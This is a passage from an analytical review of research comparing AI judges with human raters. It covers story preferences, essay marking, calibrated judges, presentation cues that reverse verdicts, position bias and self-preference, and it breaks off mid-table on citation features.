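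For the GPT pairs, the readers' majority has to be estimated. If each reader chose GPT-5 at their own average rate, independently of the others, GPT-5 would win a majority in about 72% of the "auto" pairs and 78% of the "high" pairs. With the DeepSeek pairs included, the reasoning models would win about 36 of 60 pairs, or 60%. Counting pairs instead of votes narrows the 43-percentage-point gap between readers and judges by only about 5 points.

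The ensemble favoured the reasoning models in 98.3% of its 60 overall choices. Each reader also made 60 overall choices, and individual readers favoured the reasoning models in between 36.7% and 80% of them.

However, the judges may be right to choose GPT-5's story every time. Using a statistical model, the researchers detected no difference between the GPT pairs in how likely readers were to choose GPT-5 overall. A small majority of the wider public may therefore prefer GPT-5's story in every pair, and samples of seven readers could sometimes go the other way by chance. In that case, a judge that always predicted the wider majority would choose GPT-5 40 times out of 40.

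The DeepSeek pairs are much stronger evidence against the judges, because the majority of readers usually disagreed with the judges on them. Part of the disagreement may arise because the researchers gave the five qualities equal weight when they defined the judges' overall preference, while readers could weigh them as they liked. R1 received 52% of readers' votes averaged over the five qualities, but 42.9% when readers chose an overall winner. Readers found R1's stories less engaging, and engagement may have mattered more to them than complexity.

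### How a small gap becomes a near-unanimous verdict

The judges' verdicts were nearly unanimous, but they gave the two stories in each pair similar scores. On average, they gave the reasoning model's story 0.411 points more on the five-point scale. The gap was about 0.5 for the GPT pairs and 0.214 for DeepSeek.

Choosing the higher score discards the size of the gap. Suppose two judges each score five pairs, and both give the reasoning model an average lead of 0.4 points:

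| Pair | First judge's gap | Second judge's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| 5 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Pairs won by the reasoning model | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first judge slightly prefers the reasoning model's story in every pair, while the second has strong preferences but often switches between models. A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's stories, regardless of how strongly, so it makes the first judge's preference for the reasoning model look much stronger than the second's.

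Averaging the five qualities made the verdicts even more uniform. For DeepSeek, the judges favoured R1 in 62.5% to 87.5% of pairs on single qualities but in 95% on the average. Errors on different qualities partly cancelling out would produce roughly this increase. The gaps on single qualities averaged 0.214 points in R1's favour, with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so if they follow a bell curve, R1 should score higher in about 75% of them. If the five gaps in a pair were also independent, R1 would have the higher average 94% of the time.

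In one DeepSeek pair, all seven readers preferred V3's story, and one complained that R1's took too long to reach the premise. The AI judges gave V3's story a 0.32-point lead on empathy but scored R1's higher on three other qualities, and R1's average score was 0.12 points higher. This counted as a win for R1, with the same weight as any other win.

A larger gap between two stories' AI scores can also be misleading. For the premise "Hide something from your reader until the very end", GPT-4o wrote about a girl grieving for her brother, and GPT-5 wrote a story whose narrator turns out to be a house. All seven readers found GPT-4o's story more empathetic, and five preferred it overall. The AI judges favored GPT-5's story by an average of 0.47 points. They gave it 5.00 for empathy, compared with 4.90 for GPT-4o's story, and full marks on three other qualities.

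These scores alone don't show whether 0.4 points is a strong preference, because readers chose between stories and didn't score them. To find out, one could group pairs by the gap in the judges' scores and calculate the share of readers who chose the higher-scoring story in each group. The researchers released both the votes and the scores, so this would need no new data, although 60 pairs would give only a rough answer.

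### Seven readers who rarely agreed

Readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070 over the five qualities and the overall choice, and two readers chose the same story 53.9% of the time. Alpha was highest for empathy, at 0.186, and only 0.038 for the overall choice.

The researchers argue that this reflects real differences in taste. Each reader's median time per pair was between 108 and 418 seconds, and their pace stayed steady. For six of the seven readers, at least one quality predicted their overall choice fairly well, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83. Two readers seemed to rely mainly on engagement and authenticity, while another two gave weight to most of the qualities.

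That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reader who picked a favourite on a whim and then ticked it for most of the qualities would also be consistent. The researchers also point out that readers agreed unanimously on three pairs, but seven people flipping coins would agree on about one pair in 60, so three is only slightly surprising. A better test would be to have readers judge some pairs again a week later. If each reader mostly repeated their own choices while still disagreeing with the others, taste would probably explain the disagreement. If not, many of the votes were probably guesses, which a tie option would have revealed.

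The new stories were close in quality, which also helps explain why a judge that correlated at 0.644 with people on older stories did so badly on them. The older stories included work by Reddit users and much weaker models from 2023, and averages of five people's ratings had a reliability of 0.60. In the new study, the comparable figure was about 0.27. A correlation shrinks when the differences between items shrink and the errors don't. With the same errors, a correlation of 0.644 would fall to about 0.39 if the spread in quality halved, and to about 0.21 if the spread fell to a quarter. The narrower spread could explain random mistakes on the new pairs, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the verdicts favoured the reasoning model.

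### Shorter sentences

Sentence length explains some of the lean towards GPT-5. Its sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and the judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, especially for engagement (a correlation of −0.70). Readers also tended to choose the reasoning model more often when its sentences were shorter relative to the other model's (−0.59). Shorter sentences may have made the stories better, or they may coincide with something else GPT-5 does well.

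Sentence length can't explain the verdicts on the DeepSeek models, because R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost the same length and the judges still chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. R1's story was longer in every pair, by 95 words on average, so the judges may have rewarded length or the detail that came with it. But these pairs can't separate the effect of length from the effect of other differences between the two models' stories.

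The researchers also considered whether the judges favoured familiar text. They measured how predictable each story's text was for Llama 3.1 70B, the model behind three of the five set-ups. The reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs, so familiarity is an unlikely explanation. Changing one feature of a story at a time, such as splitting its long sentences, would test these explanations more directly.

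### The same order with a larger gap

In the story study, small score gaps produced extreme win rates. By contrast, *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) found that a person and an AI judge had similar win rates but very different score gaps. Decompiled code is code that a program reconstructs from software after the original names and comments are gone. A language model rewrote this code with descriptive names and explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 (the AI judge) and one volunteer then rated the raw and rewritten versions of 20 functions from 1 to 5.

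| | Raw code | Rewritten code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| AI judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The AI judge and the volunteer each preferred the rewritten version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the judge's ratings of the two versions was about 2.8 times as large as the volunteer's. More than three-quarters of that difference came from the raw code, which the volunteer found moderately useful and the judge found nearly useless. Win rates alone would not have shown this disagreement.

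Asjad reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between the judge's ratings and the person's, and concludes that the two ranked the versions alike. The correlation mostly reflects that both rated the rewritten code higher. It covers 40 ratings, 20 of raw code and 20 of rewritten code. If two raters placed every rewritten version above every raw one and agreed on nothing else, their rank correlation would still be about 0.75.

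It's also unclear whose gap was more accurate. The volunteer had no experience in reverse engineering, which is what people use decompiled code for, and may not have realised how little the raw version would help a specialist. When the volunteer rated four pairs again, only a quarter of the ratings were identical. But Anthropic made both the judge and the model that did most of the rewriting, so the judge might have favoured a familiar style. The ratio of 2.8 comes from one volunteer and 20 pairs, so it shouldn't be applied to other tasks.

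AI judges don't always exaggerate how much better one text is than another. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ratings of GPT-5.4's analyses of free-speech cases at the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 wrote some analyses from a basic prompt and others from a prompt in which a legal expert had set out the reasoning steps. Three senior law students rated the expert prompt's analyses 0.50 points more comprehensive on average, and three AI judges rated them 0.52 points higher.

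### Judges that agree with each other

As on MT-Bench, agreement among the three AI judges in the legal study was weak evidence that they were right. On comprehensiveness, their alpha was 0.41, compared with 0.09 among the students. But their correlations with the students' average scores were only 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. Similarly, if three judges all added a point for every heading, they would agree closely, but their scores would mostly reflect the number of headings.

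The low correlations are partly due to the students' ratings, which clustered near the top of the scale and were within a point of each other 87% of the time, leaving little variation to predict. Noise in the ratings also limits the correlation any judge could reach, as it did with the lay raters of emotional support. If we take 0.09 as the reliability of one student's ratings, the highest correlation a judge could reach with the average of three students is about 0.48. By that standard, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is fair and Claude's 0.16 is poor. The judges were consistent only on some questions. On conciseness, their alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11.

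Agreement among the five story judges is even less informative, because three of them used the same model with different instructions and so were bound to share many errors. All five favoured the reasoning models, in 87% to 99% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

### Marks that bunch in the middle

AI marks for university essays show a different distortion. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026 by a project led from Cambridge, compared AI marks with the official marks of psychology students. The 761 essays came from 125 students at three universities, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them out of 100.

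The AI marks bunched towards the middle. On average, every model gave several points less than the examiners to essays the examiners had marked at 75, and several points more to essays they had marked at 50. OpRaise scored the spread of each model's marks, with 1 meaning the same spread as the examiners' marks. The models scored between 0.47 and 0.82. Prompts designed to correct the problem didn't help. Neither did combining the models, because they all bunched their marks in the same way.

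| University | Same degree class as examiners | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The table shows the three models' combined marks. The researchers suspect that accuracy was highest at Cambridge because its marks varied least. When a model's marks are bunched together, its accuracy suffers less if most of the real marks are also close together.

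As in the legal study, the models agreed with each other more than with people, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for every pair of models. They were also very consistent over time. Gemini and Claude gave identical marks at least 98% of the time when they marked 100 essays repeatedly over five days.

Some of the apparent bunching would also occur with a second human examiner. An essay with a mark of 75 is more likely than most to have had a generous examiner, so another examiner would give it slightly less on average. Examiners' errors also make their marks more spread out than the essays' actual quality. If the reliability of their marks were 0.6, and OpRaise's score compares standard deviations, a perfectly accurate marker would score about √0.6, or 0.77. Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham would then not indicate bunching, but Gemini's 0.47 at Cambridge still would. Having a second examiner mark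 some of the essays without seeing the first mark would show how much of the bunching is specific to AI.

### Why marks shrink and verdicts harden

A marker who is unsure about an essay can make smaller errors on average by giving a mark near the middle. If a model's marks correlate at 0.5 with examiners' marks, its squared errors will be smallest when its marks are half as spread out as theirs. Language models may have learned a similar strategy, though OpRaise's results can't show why their marks bunch together.

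Pairwise verdicts remove any benefit from caution. A model can place two essays very close together, but once someone asks which is better, a gap of one point gives the same answer as a gap of 20. Suppose a model moves every mark halfway towards 60, always gives the same essay the same mark, and otherwise gets the order right. Suppose also that a human examiner's marks vary around the average examiner's with a standard deviation of 5 points:

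| Average examiners' marks | Single examiners who put the first essay higher | AI marks | AI verdicts for the first essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and 50 | Over 99% | 67.5 and 55 | 100% |
| 66 and 60 | 80% | 63 and 60 | 100% |
| 62 and 60 | 61% | 61 and 60 | 100% |

The model understates every difference in marks and also overstates agreement on every close pair. Its consistency, though usually useful, makes the overstatement worse because its verdict never varies as examiners' opinions do. This consistency, along with people's greater use of ties, may partly explain why the Elo ratings based on GPT-4's judgments in Wu and Aji's experiment were so much further apart than those based on people's.

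The same judge can therefore give closely bunched scores and near-unanimous verdicts. But AI scores don't always understate differences, since the judge of decompiled code used nearly the whole scale. A win rate can't show whether a score gap is too small, too large or about right. The size of a preference is worth keeping for training, where it can matter as well as the direction.

### Training a judge to predict the split

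A judge could estimate how many people would choose each response instead of naming a winner. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to do this. Given a prompt and two responses, each trained judge writes an estimated probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer response B.

They tried two ways of training it. In the first, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and taught the judge to reproduce the share of votes for B. In the second, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning. The version that worked best rewarded the judge by

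reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the judge's stated probability and y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 if it went to A.

This reward trains the judge to report a 60–40 split even though no single vote can reveal one. Suppose 60% of people prefer B. A judge that answers 60% scores 0.84 when the vote goes to B and 0.64 when it goes to A, for an average of 0.76. A judge that answers 100% scores 1 or 0, for an average of only 0.60. If the reward were one point for naming the side that got the vote, the best strategy would be to always choose B, and the judge would learn to ignore the 40% who prefer A.

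Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each. For comparison, they asked the untrained models for a probability. They also tried temperature scaling, which takes the model's probabilities of answering A or B and adjusts its confidence by a single factor fitted to labelled examples. Typical error here means the square root of the mean squared error.

| Judge | Typical error in predicted share | Agreement with majority vote |
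|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 35 points | 77.7% |
| Gemma, temperature scaling | 29 points | 80.7% |
| Gemma, ten votes per pair | 31 points | 83.1% |
| Gemma, one vote per pair | 28 points | 87.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 43 points | 67.2% |
| Qwen, temperature scaling | 34 points | 74.0% |
| Qwen, ten votes per pair | 34 points | 82.6% |
| Qwen, one vote per pair | 30 points | 85.8% |

Training on single votes gave the best results on both measures. This suggests using a fixed budget to collect one vote on each of many pairs. However, the comparison changed both the training method and the number of pairs, so either could explain the result. Training also made the judges much less sensitive to the order of the responses.

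The improvement in predicting the split was more modest. For Gemma, temperature scaling, a much simpler method, came within two points of the best trained judge and did slightly better on a standard measure of whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The typical error of 28 points is also large, since a judge could report a 55–45 split as 83–17. Chance variation among ten votes accounts for at most a third of the squared error.

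A more basic limitation is that the votes came from an AI model. Few datasets contain enough human votes per pair, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote while playing randomly chosen characters. The judges therefore learned to predict how one AI model's answers vary, which may differ from how people disagree.

The one test with human labels used 1,000 comparisons from an existing dataset, PandaLM, each labeled by three annotators. Gemma trained on single votes matched the human majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. But their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were almost the same, at 0.622 and 0.618. The test measured only whether the judge picked the majority's choice, not whether it predicted how divided people were.

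The story pairs would be a harder test for temperature scaling. It could turn a near-certain verdict for GPT-5 into something like the readers' 60%, but it could only weaken the judges' preference for R1, not reverse it to match the readers' lean towards V3. Correcting that would require training on a large number of readers' votes, since two readers agreed only about half the time.

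## Changes of presentation that reverse an AI judge's choice

The story study couldn't show whether the AI judges were rewarding length or something associated with it. Researchers can separate the two by changing one feature of a response and asking the judge again. A team from Microsoft and Yonsei University did this with a method called HUB-J in *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint. When they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). The HUB-J figures below also come from that news report, because the paper's abstract gives none.

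### From disagreements to rewrites

HUB-J starts with comparisons on which AI judges and people chose different responses. The researchers collected 1,830 of these from five public preference datasets. EconoTimes calls them unanimous mismatches, which probably means that every AI judge in the study chose the response people had rejected. HUB-J then automatically searches them for features that might explain the judges' choices, such as list formatting or a professional tone.

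Most earlier tests started from a list of known biases. *BiasScope* (2026) also searches for unknown ones, but it relies entirely on language models, so it could flag a preference that people share. Starting from pairs on which judges and people disagreed makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a feature can be common in those pairs simply because it is common everywhere. Suppose 60% of the responses the judges preferred in those pairs are lists. If 60% of the responses that judges and people both preferred in other pairs are also lists, lists don't explain the disagreement.

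The second stage uses pairs of answers on which the judge and people agreed. Suppose both preferred a short, clear answer about removing a wine stain to a rambling one. The researchers could turn the rambling answer into a list, leave the other unchanged and ask the judge again. If the judge now chooses the rambling answer, its verdict has reversed.

Such a reversal is stronger evidence than a correlation between lists and wins. In ordinary data, answers with lists may also be longer, more complete or written by better models, so a judge that chose only by completeness could still pick them more often. A regression can adjust only for the differences that researchers have measured. A rewrite keeps the question and the competing answer the same, so the reversal must come from something in the edit or from the judge's inconsistency.

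### What the reversal rates include

The researchers measured how often adding each of five features reversed a verdict, on average:

| Feature | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Implementation focus | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The news report's subtitle gives 28.6% as the average for all five features, but the five rates average 16.0%, so 28.6% must be the rate for lists alone. In a separate test on held-out cases, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

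Some of these reversals would probably have happened without the added feature. Jha found that a judge changed more than half of its verdicts when only the output format changed. Selecting pairs on which the judge agreed with people adds to the problem. A judge that is undecided about a pair will sometimes match the human choice by chance, and it may reverse its choice when given almost any version of the pair again.

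Extra rewrites would show how much of a reversal rate is due to the feature. Here are invented results for a judge and 100 pairs on which it first agreed with people:

| Change to the pair | Reversed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Reword the losing answer without making it a list | 10 |
| Turn the losing answer into a list | 28 |
| Turn the winning answer into a list | 4 |

About 18 of the 28 reversals would then be due to the list. The last row supports this, since a list also makes the judge less likely to switch away from an answer it already preferred.

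HUB-J's own figures allow a rougher check. If inconsistency affects all five rewrites about equally, it accounts for at most about 8 points of any reversal rate, because the rate for narrative structure is only 7.9%. It could explain most of the reversals for jargon and narrative structure, but would leave about 20 points of the rate for lists unexplained. GPT-4o may be less consistent than the average judge. When Chen and colleagues had it compare research proposals, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 45.0% of the time.

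The researchers also propose a correction that doesn't require retraining the judge. It estimates how far each feature shifts a judge's decisions and subtracts that amount. Suppose a judge favours a list over a plain answer by 0.6 points, and list formatting normally adds 0.9 points to an answer's score. After the subtraction, the plain answer wins by 0.3.

The correction fixed about 31.8% of the preference shifts that the researchers attributed to bias. It may have missed the rest partly because it subtracts a typical effect, while a list might matter a lot in one pair of answers and not at all in another. The repair rate also doesn't count any sound verdicts the correction may have overturned, such as when an answer deserved to win partly because it was a list.

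### When a rewrite changes the answer itself

Rewriting an answer to change its presentation can also change its quality. *VoirDire* (2026), which presents a method for combining scores from several AI judges, uses an existing set of answers that GPT-4 wrote and then rewrote with richer formatting or added references. In one example, a passage about night and day gains a heading, bold type and a picture of the sun, but its sentences stay the same. The paper warns that these rewrites can also rephrase or expand an answer, in which case a higher score could be fair.

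This matters especially for HUB-J because the two features with the highest reversal rates are probably the hardest to add without changing the content. A rewriter may have to add items to make a list comprehensive, and giving an answer an implementation focus presumably means saying more about how to do something. Jargon and tone are closer to pure presentation, and both had lower reversal rates.

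Researchers can make the comparison fairer by rewriting an answer twice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes one instruction for making an answer vague, by touching briefly on many aspects of the question, and another for making the vague version concrete again at about the same length. The judge then compares two model rewrites rather than a rewrite and an untouched original, and length doesn't decide the outcome. But the two versions still differ in content, so someone has to decide which is better.

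In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) present JudgeBiasBench, a test set covering 12 kinds of bias, including preferences for longer answers, confident answers and answers that flatter the user. For each kind, they sampled 500 pairs of responses that people had already labelled and added the relevant cue. They then used a strong AI model to check each pair and dropped those in which, according to the model, the better response had changed.

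That check removes some rewrites that really improved the weaker answer. But if a cue biases the checking model, the check will also remove the pairs in which that cue is most persuasive, and the test will understate the bias. The human labels can't show which of the removed rewrites were real improvements, because people labeled the answers before the cues were added.

Zhou and colleagues also separate bias from ordinary mistakes. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an ordinary mistake, because no cue is needed to explain it. An example of bias is a judge that correctly rejects the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, but accepts it once the answer cites an invented book called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. The researchers therefore measure bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the change.

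Researchers tested 11 models that write out verdicts and seven that only produce scores, as most reward models do. Both groups had substantial biases, but individual judges varied widely in which presentation cues swayed them. Training judges on examples in which the worse answer carried the cues reduced the biases and largely preserved accuracy on other comparisons.

Adding a cue outside the answer changes its presentation without changing its content. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, put the label "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the same answer, or added a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. They also tried notes about careful revision and about the author's social identity. Other tests changed the answer's wording by adding filler phrases or altering the tone, and human raters confirmed that these rewrites had preserved quality.

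Seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable cues raised them. This may be partly because the original answers came from strong models and may already have had high scores, which would leave less room for an increase. Some cues may also be relevant. A person who can't check an answer might sensibly give weight to the opinion of 92% of reviewers, but a judge asked to assess the answer itself should not.

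### How people respond to the same change

A reversal makes a judge a worse stand-in for people only if people would have kept their original choice. They might reverse too, since participants in the memory study tended to choose answers with more headings, and Wu and Aji's crowdworkers cared more about length than about factual errors. Suppose adding a list to an answer reverses 28 of a judge's 100 verdicts. If most people also switch on 20 of those 28 pairs, only eight of the judge's reversals differ from what people do.

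Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five AI judges and included a small comparison with people. In some pairs of answers, the content was the same but one answer was in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code that marks headings and bold type with symbols. In other pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but supposedly no better. The correct verdict in both tests was a tie.

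Each score below is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer. If a judge never declares a tie, a score of +0.76 means it chose the markdown answer 88% of the time.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
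| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik concludes that every judge had a much stronger bias for style than for length, but Llama's scores contradict this. The test also included longer answers that were more complete because the shorter versions had been cut off partway. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Gemini and Llama therefore seem to reward length whether or not it adds anything, while Claude and GPT-4o are better at telling whether it does.

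Two people judged 30 of the style pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Soumik takes this to confirm that the preference is a bias and doesn't reflect better readability. Chance could explain the gap between the human figure and the judge at 73%, though not the one at 97%, because the human figure rests on only 60 choices and has a margin of error of at least 13 points either way. Two annotators can't represent readers in general, and a preference for markdown may depend on whether the screen turns the symbols into headings and bold type.

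Soumik's results for GPT-4o are hard to reconcile with HUB-J's. GPT-4o showed little preference for markdown or length in Soumik's test, but in HUB-J it reversed its choice more often than the average judge when answers were turned into lists, and changes in length reversed more than a third of its verdicts. It may be responding to the extra coverage in a comprehensive list and not to formatting alone. The two measures also treat inconsistency differently. A judge that chose at random between two equal answers would score close to zero in Soumik's test because its choices would cancel out, but would reverse about half of its verdicts in a rewrite test. Running both measures on the same pairs, with a neutral rewording for comparison, would show which explanation is right.

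*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with people on a much larger scale, with 2,205 pairs of responses, about 11,000 human annotations and seven languages. Ten of its twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. The researchers used existing responses without rewriting them, so the result doesn't show whether the judges preferred the length itself or what the extra words contained.

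### Answer order in newer judges

Soumik measured position bias by showing each judge two identical answers. The scores were at most 0.04 for every judge, far below the style scores for all but GPT-4o. He calls the bias negligible and suggests that better training has largely removed it. But a judge that detects that the answers are identical will declare a tie, however much order would affect its choice between different answers. The answers in the style pairs differed visibly, so the position and style scores aren't comparable.

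His results on MT-Bench suggest a larger effect of order. Judging each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 percentage points, although the gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. This method can help only when the two verdicts differ, so the verdict must have changed on at least 4.7% of pairs. Some of those changes could be random rather than caused by the order.

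An unrelated study with the same main title, *Judging the Judges*, ran more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges and found that position bias wasn't due to chance and varied greatly between judges and tasks. Jha's three judges, all newer than Soumik's, reversed between 23.7% and 44.6% of their verdicts when the order changed. Position bias therefore persists, though some judges now have very little.

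A judge can reverse its choices often when the answers are swapped without favouring either position overall. Suppose it judges 100 pairs in both orders and reverses on 30, choosing whichever answer comes first in 15 and whichever comes second in the other 15. It will have chosen each position exactly half the time. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro split its choices almost evenly between the two positions, which is good evidence that it favoured neither position overall, but not that its verdicts were stable.

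The same distinction complicates comparisons with people. The post *superintelligent judges*, by the assessment company No More Marking, describes a model that compared pairs of scripts teachers had already judged. Swapping the order of the scripts changed 23% of the model's decisions, usually in favour of the second script. In the company's records of about 37 million human decisions, people chose the script on the left 51% of the time.

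People have very little overall lean towards one side, but the 51% figure doesn't measure how often they would reverse their choices. In the memory study, participants changed their choice on 32% of pairs after three days. The model's reversal rate of 23% might not seem high by comparison, but its reversals mostly favoured one side.

### Traces of the cues inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked at what happens inside a judge when a cue changes its score. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt for the original and altered versions of each answer in three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B).

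They then selected cases in which the cue had changed the score, using a threshold of two points out of ten. Each type of cue had shifted the activations in a characteristic direction, which became more distinct in later layers. Several methods of estimating this direction gave similar results.

To test whether the direction affects scores, they changed the activations at one layer and let the rest of the model run as usual:

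new activations = old activations + α × bias direction

Here α sets the size and sign of the push. Pushing an unaltered answer's activations along the direction changed its score in much the same way as the cue had. Pushing an altered answer's activations the opposite way brought its score back towards the original. Pushes of the same size in random directions had about a tenth of the effect.

The researchers tested whether they had simply found a direction for "give a lower score" by applying the direction for one type of cue to answers carrying another, and they report that the results rule this out. Pushing along the direction is enough to produce biased scores, but they don't claim that real cues affect the judge only, or even usually, in this way.

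A judge's activations also help predict which judgments will go wrong. A simple model that used only the activations along the bias directions predicted whether a negative cue would lower a score by at least one point. On three sets of questions it hadn't seen in training, it rated an affected case as riskier than an unaffected one about 82% of the time. A method that used only the text did so about 63% of the time.

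The new questions covered different subjects but carried the same seven types of cue, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect an unfamiliar bias. The judges also scored one answer at a time, and a cue that lowers a score by one point may not reverse a choice between two answers. The method requires access to the judge's activations, which for most commercial judges only the maker has.

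### Preference for the judge's own model family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour responses from itself or related models more than their quality warrants. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models for this bias in 2026, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). They used pairs of responses of equal quality, so that any consistent preference for the judge's own response would count as bias. More capable models were no less biased, and in some comparisons they were more biased, even though one might expect them to be better at recognising quality.

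This result depends on whether the responses were equally good. The researchers built the pairs without human labels, so a strong judge may sometimes have noticed a real advantage that their method missed. If stronger models also write better responses, some of what looks like self-preference could be good judgment. Having people compare a sample of the pairs would test this. If the responses are equally good, people should choose the judge's own about half the time. Yang and colleagues also had judges score several qualities separately, which reduced the measured bias by about 31.5% on average.

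*PRIMEAPE* tested twelve pairings of a judge with a model from the same family and found self-preference in nine, mainly for overall quality and naturalness. But Soumik's judges didn't consistently prefer their own family on 50 pairs of answers from Gemini and Claude, and the OpenAI judge that Han and Kim tested strongly favoured Anthropic's models.

Tech Times attributes self-preference to familiarity. A model's own writing is highly predictable to it, so that writing may seem more fluent and receive a higher score. This would fit PRIMEAPE's result for naturalness, but familiarity didn't explain the verdicts in the story study, where the judges almost always preferred the less predictable story. To test the idea directly, researchers could have one model reword another's answer without changing its content, then see whether each judge's preference depends on the wording or the original author.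 People would need to judge the same pairs, in case the rewording had improved the answer.

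## Whether AI judges decide by simpler rules than people

Researchers often attribute an AI judge's mistakes to heuristics, simple rules that decide from an easily seen cue such as length. The reversal rates from rewriting experiments fit that explanation, but people respond to visible cues too. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether a few visible features, such as length, formatting and the number of citations, predict AI labels better than they predict human labels, even after allowing for people's inconsistency.

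### Why the allowance matters

Suppose a rule predicts an AI judge's choices 82% of the time, and the judge always answers the same question in the same way. A person follows the rule just as closely but reverses 20% of their answers at random. The rule now predicts the person's answer if it was right about the original choice and the person kept it, or if it was wrong and the person reversed it:

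0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.69

The judge looks much more rule-bound than the person, at 82% against 69%, even though both follow the rule equally closely. A reversal rate of 20% is realistic because it would produce the 68% match between sessions in the memory study.

If researchers know how often people reverse their answers, they can undo the effect. When a rule predicts a share a of someone's labels and that person reverses a share f at random, the rule's accuracy without the reversals would be

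(a − f) / (1 − 2f)

Random reversals in human labels also make people seem to care less about each feature. If being longer raises a response's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, randomly reversing 20% of the labels reduces the measured increase to 6 points. A smaller preference for length in human labels therefore doesn't by itself show that people weigh length differently from AI judges.

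Pooling labels from people with different tastes can also hide the simple rules each person follows. Suppose 60% of people always choose the longer response and 40% always choose the shorter one. A single length rule would predict only 60% of their pooled choices, while a length rule fitted to each person separately would predict all of them.

### Length and citations in answers to scientific questions

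*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used the same features to model choices by people and by AI judges. The data included 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers had compared 23 models' answers to scientific questions, and 169 from ResearchQA, where PhD-level annotators had compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every answer cited sources, and every comparison had a clear human winner.

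Four open-weight AI judges then compared the same answers in both orders. Three were general models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B. The fourth, Skywork-Critic 70B, was trained specifically to judge responses. People could open the cited sources, but the judges had only the answers.

Hou and colleagues measured the variety of an answer's citations separately from their number. Their measure of variety is

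−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and so does one that cites the same four papers twice each. An answer that cites one paper four times scores 0. They also estimated how much of each answer's content was missing from the other answer.

The table shows by how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation, holding the other features constant. Each cell gives the SciArena value first and the ResearchQA value second.

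| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 / +11.7 | +7.5 / +7.8 | +5.2 / +8.8 | +6.2 / +4.4 | +7.0 / +0.3 |
| More citations | −3.5 / −6.5 | −2.1 / +0.7 | +1.4 / +1.5 | −0.4 / −0.7 | −12.8 / −2.3 |
| Greater length | −1.2 / +21.4 | +10.1 / +9.1 | +11.1 / +11.2 | +9.4 / +5.9 | 0.0 / +2.0 |
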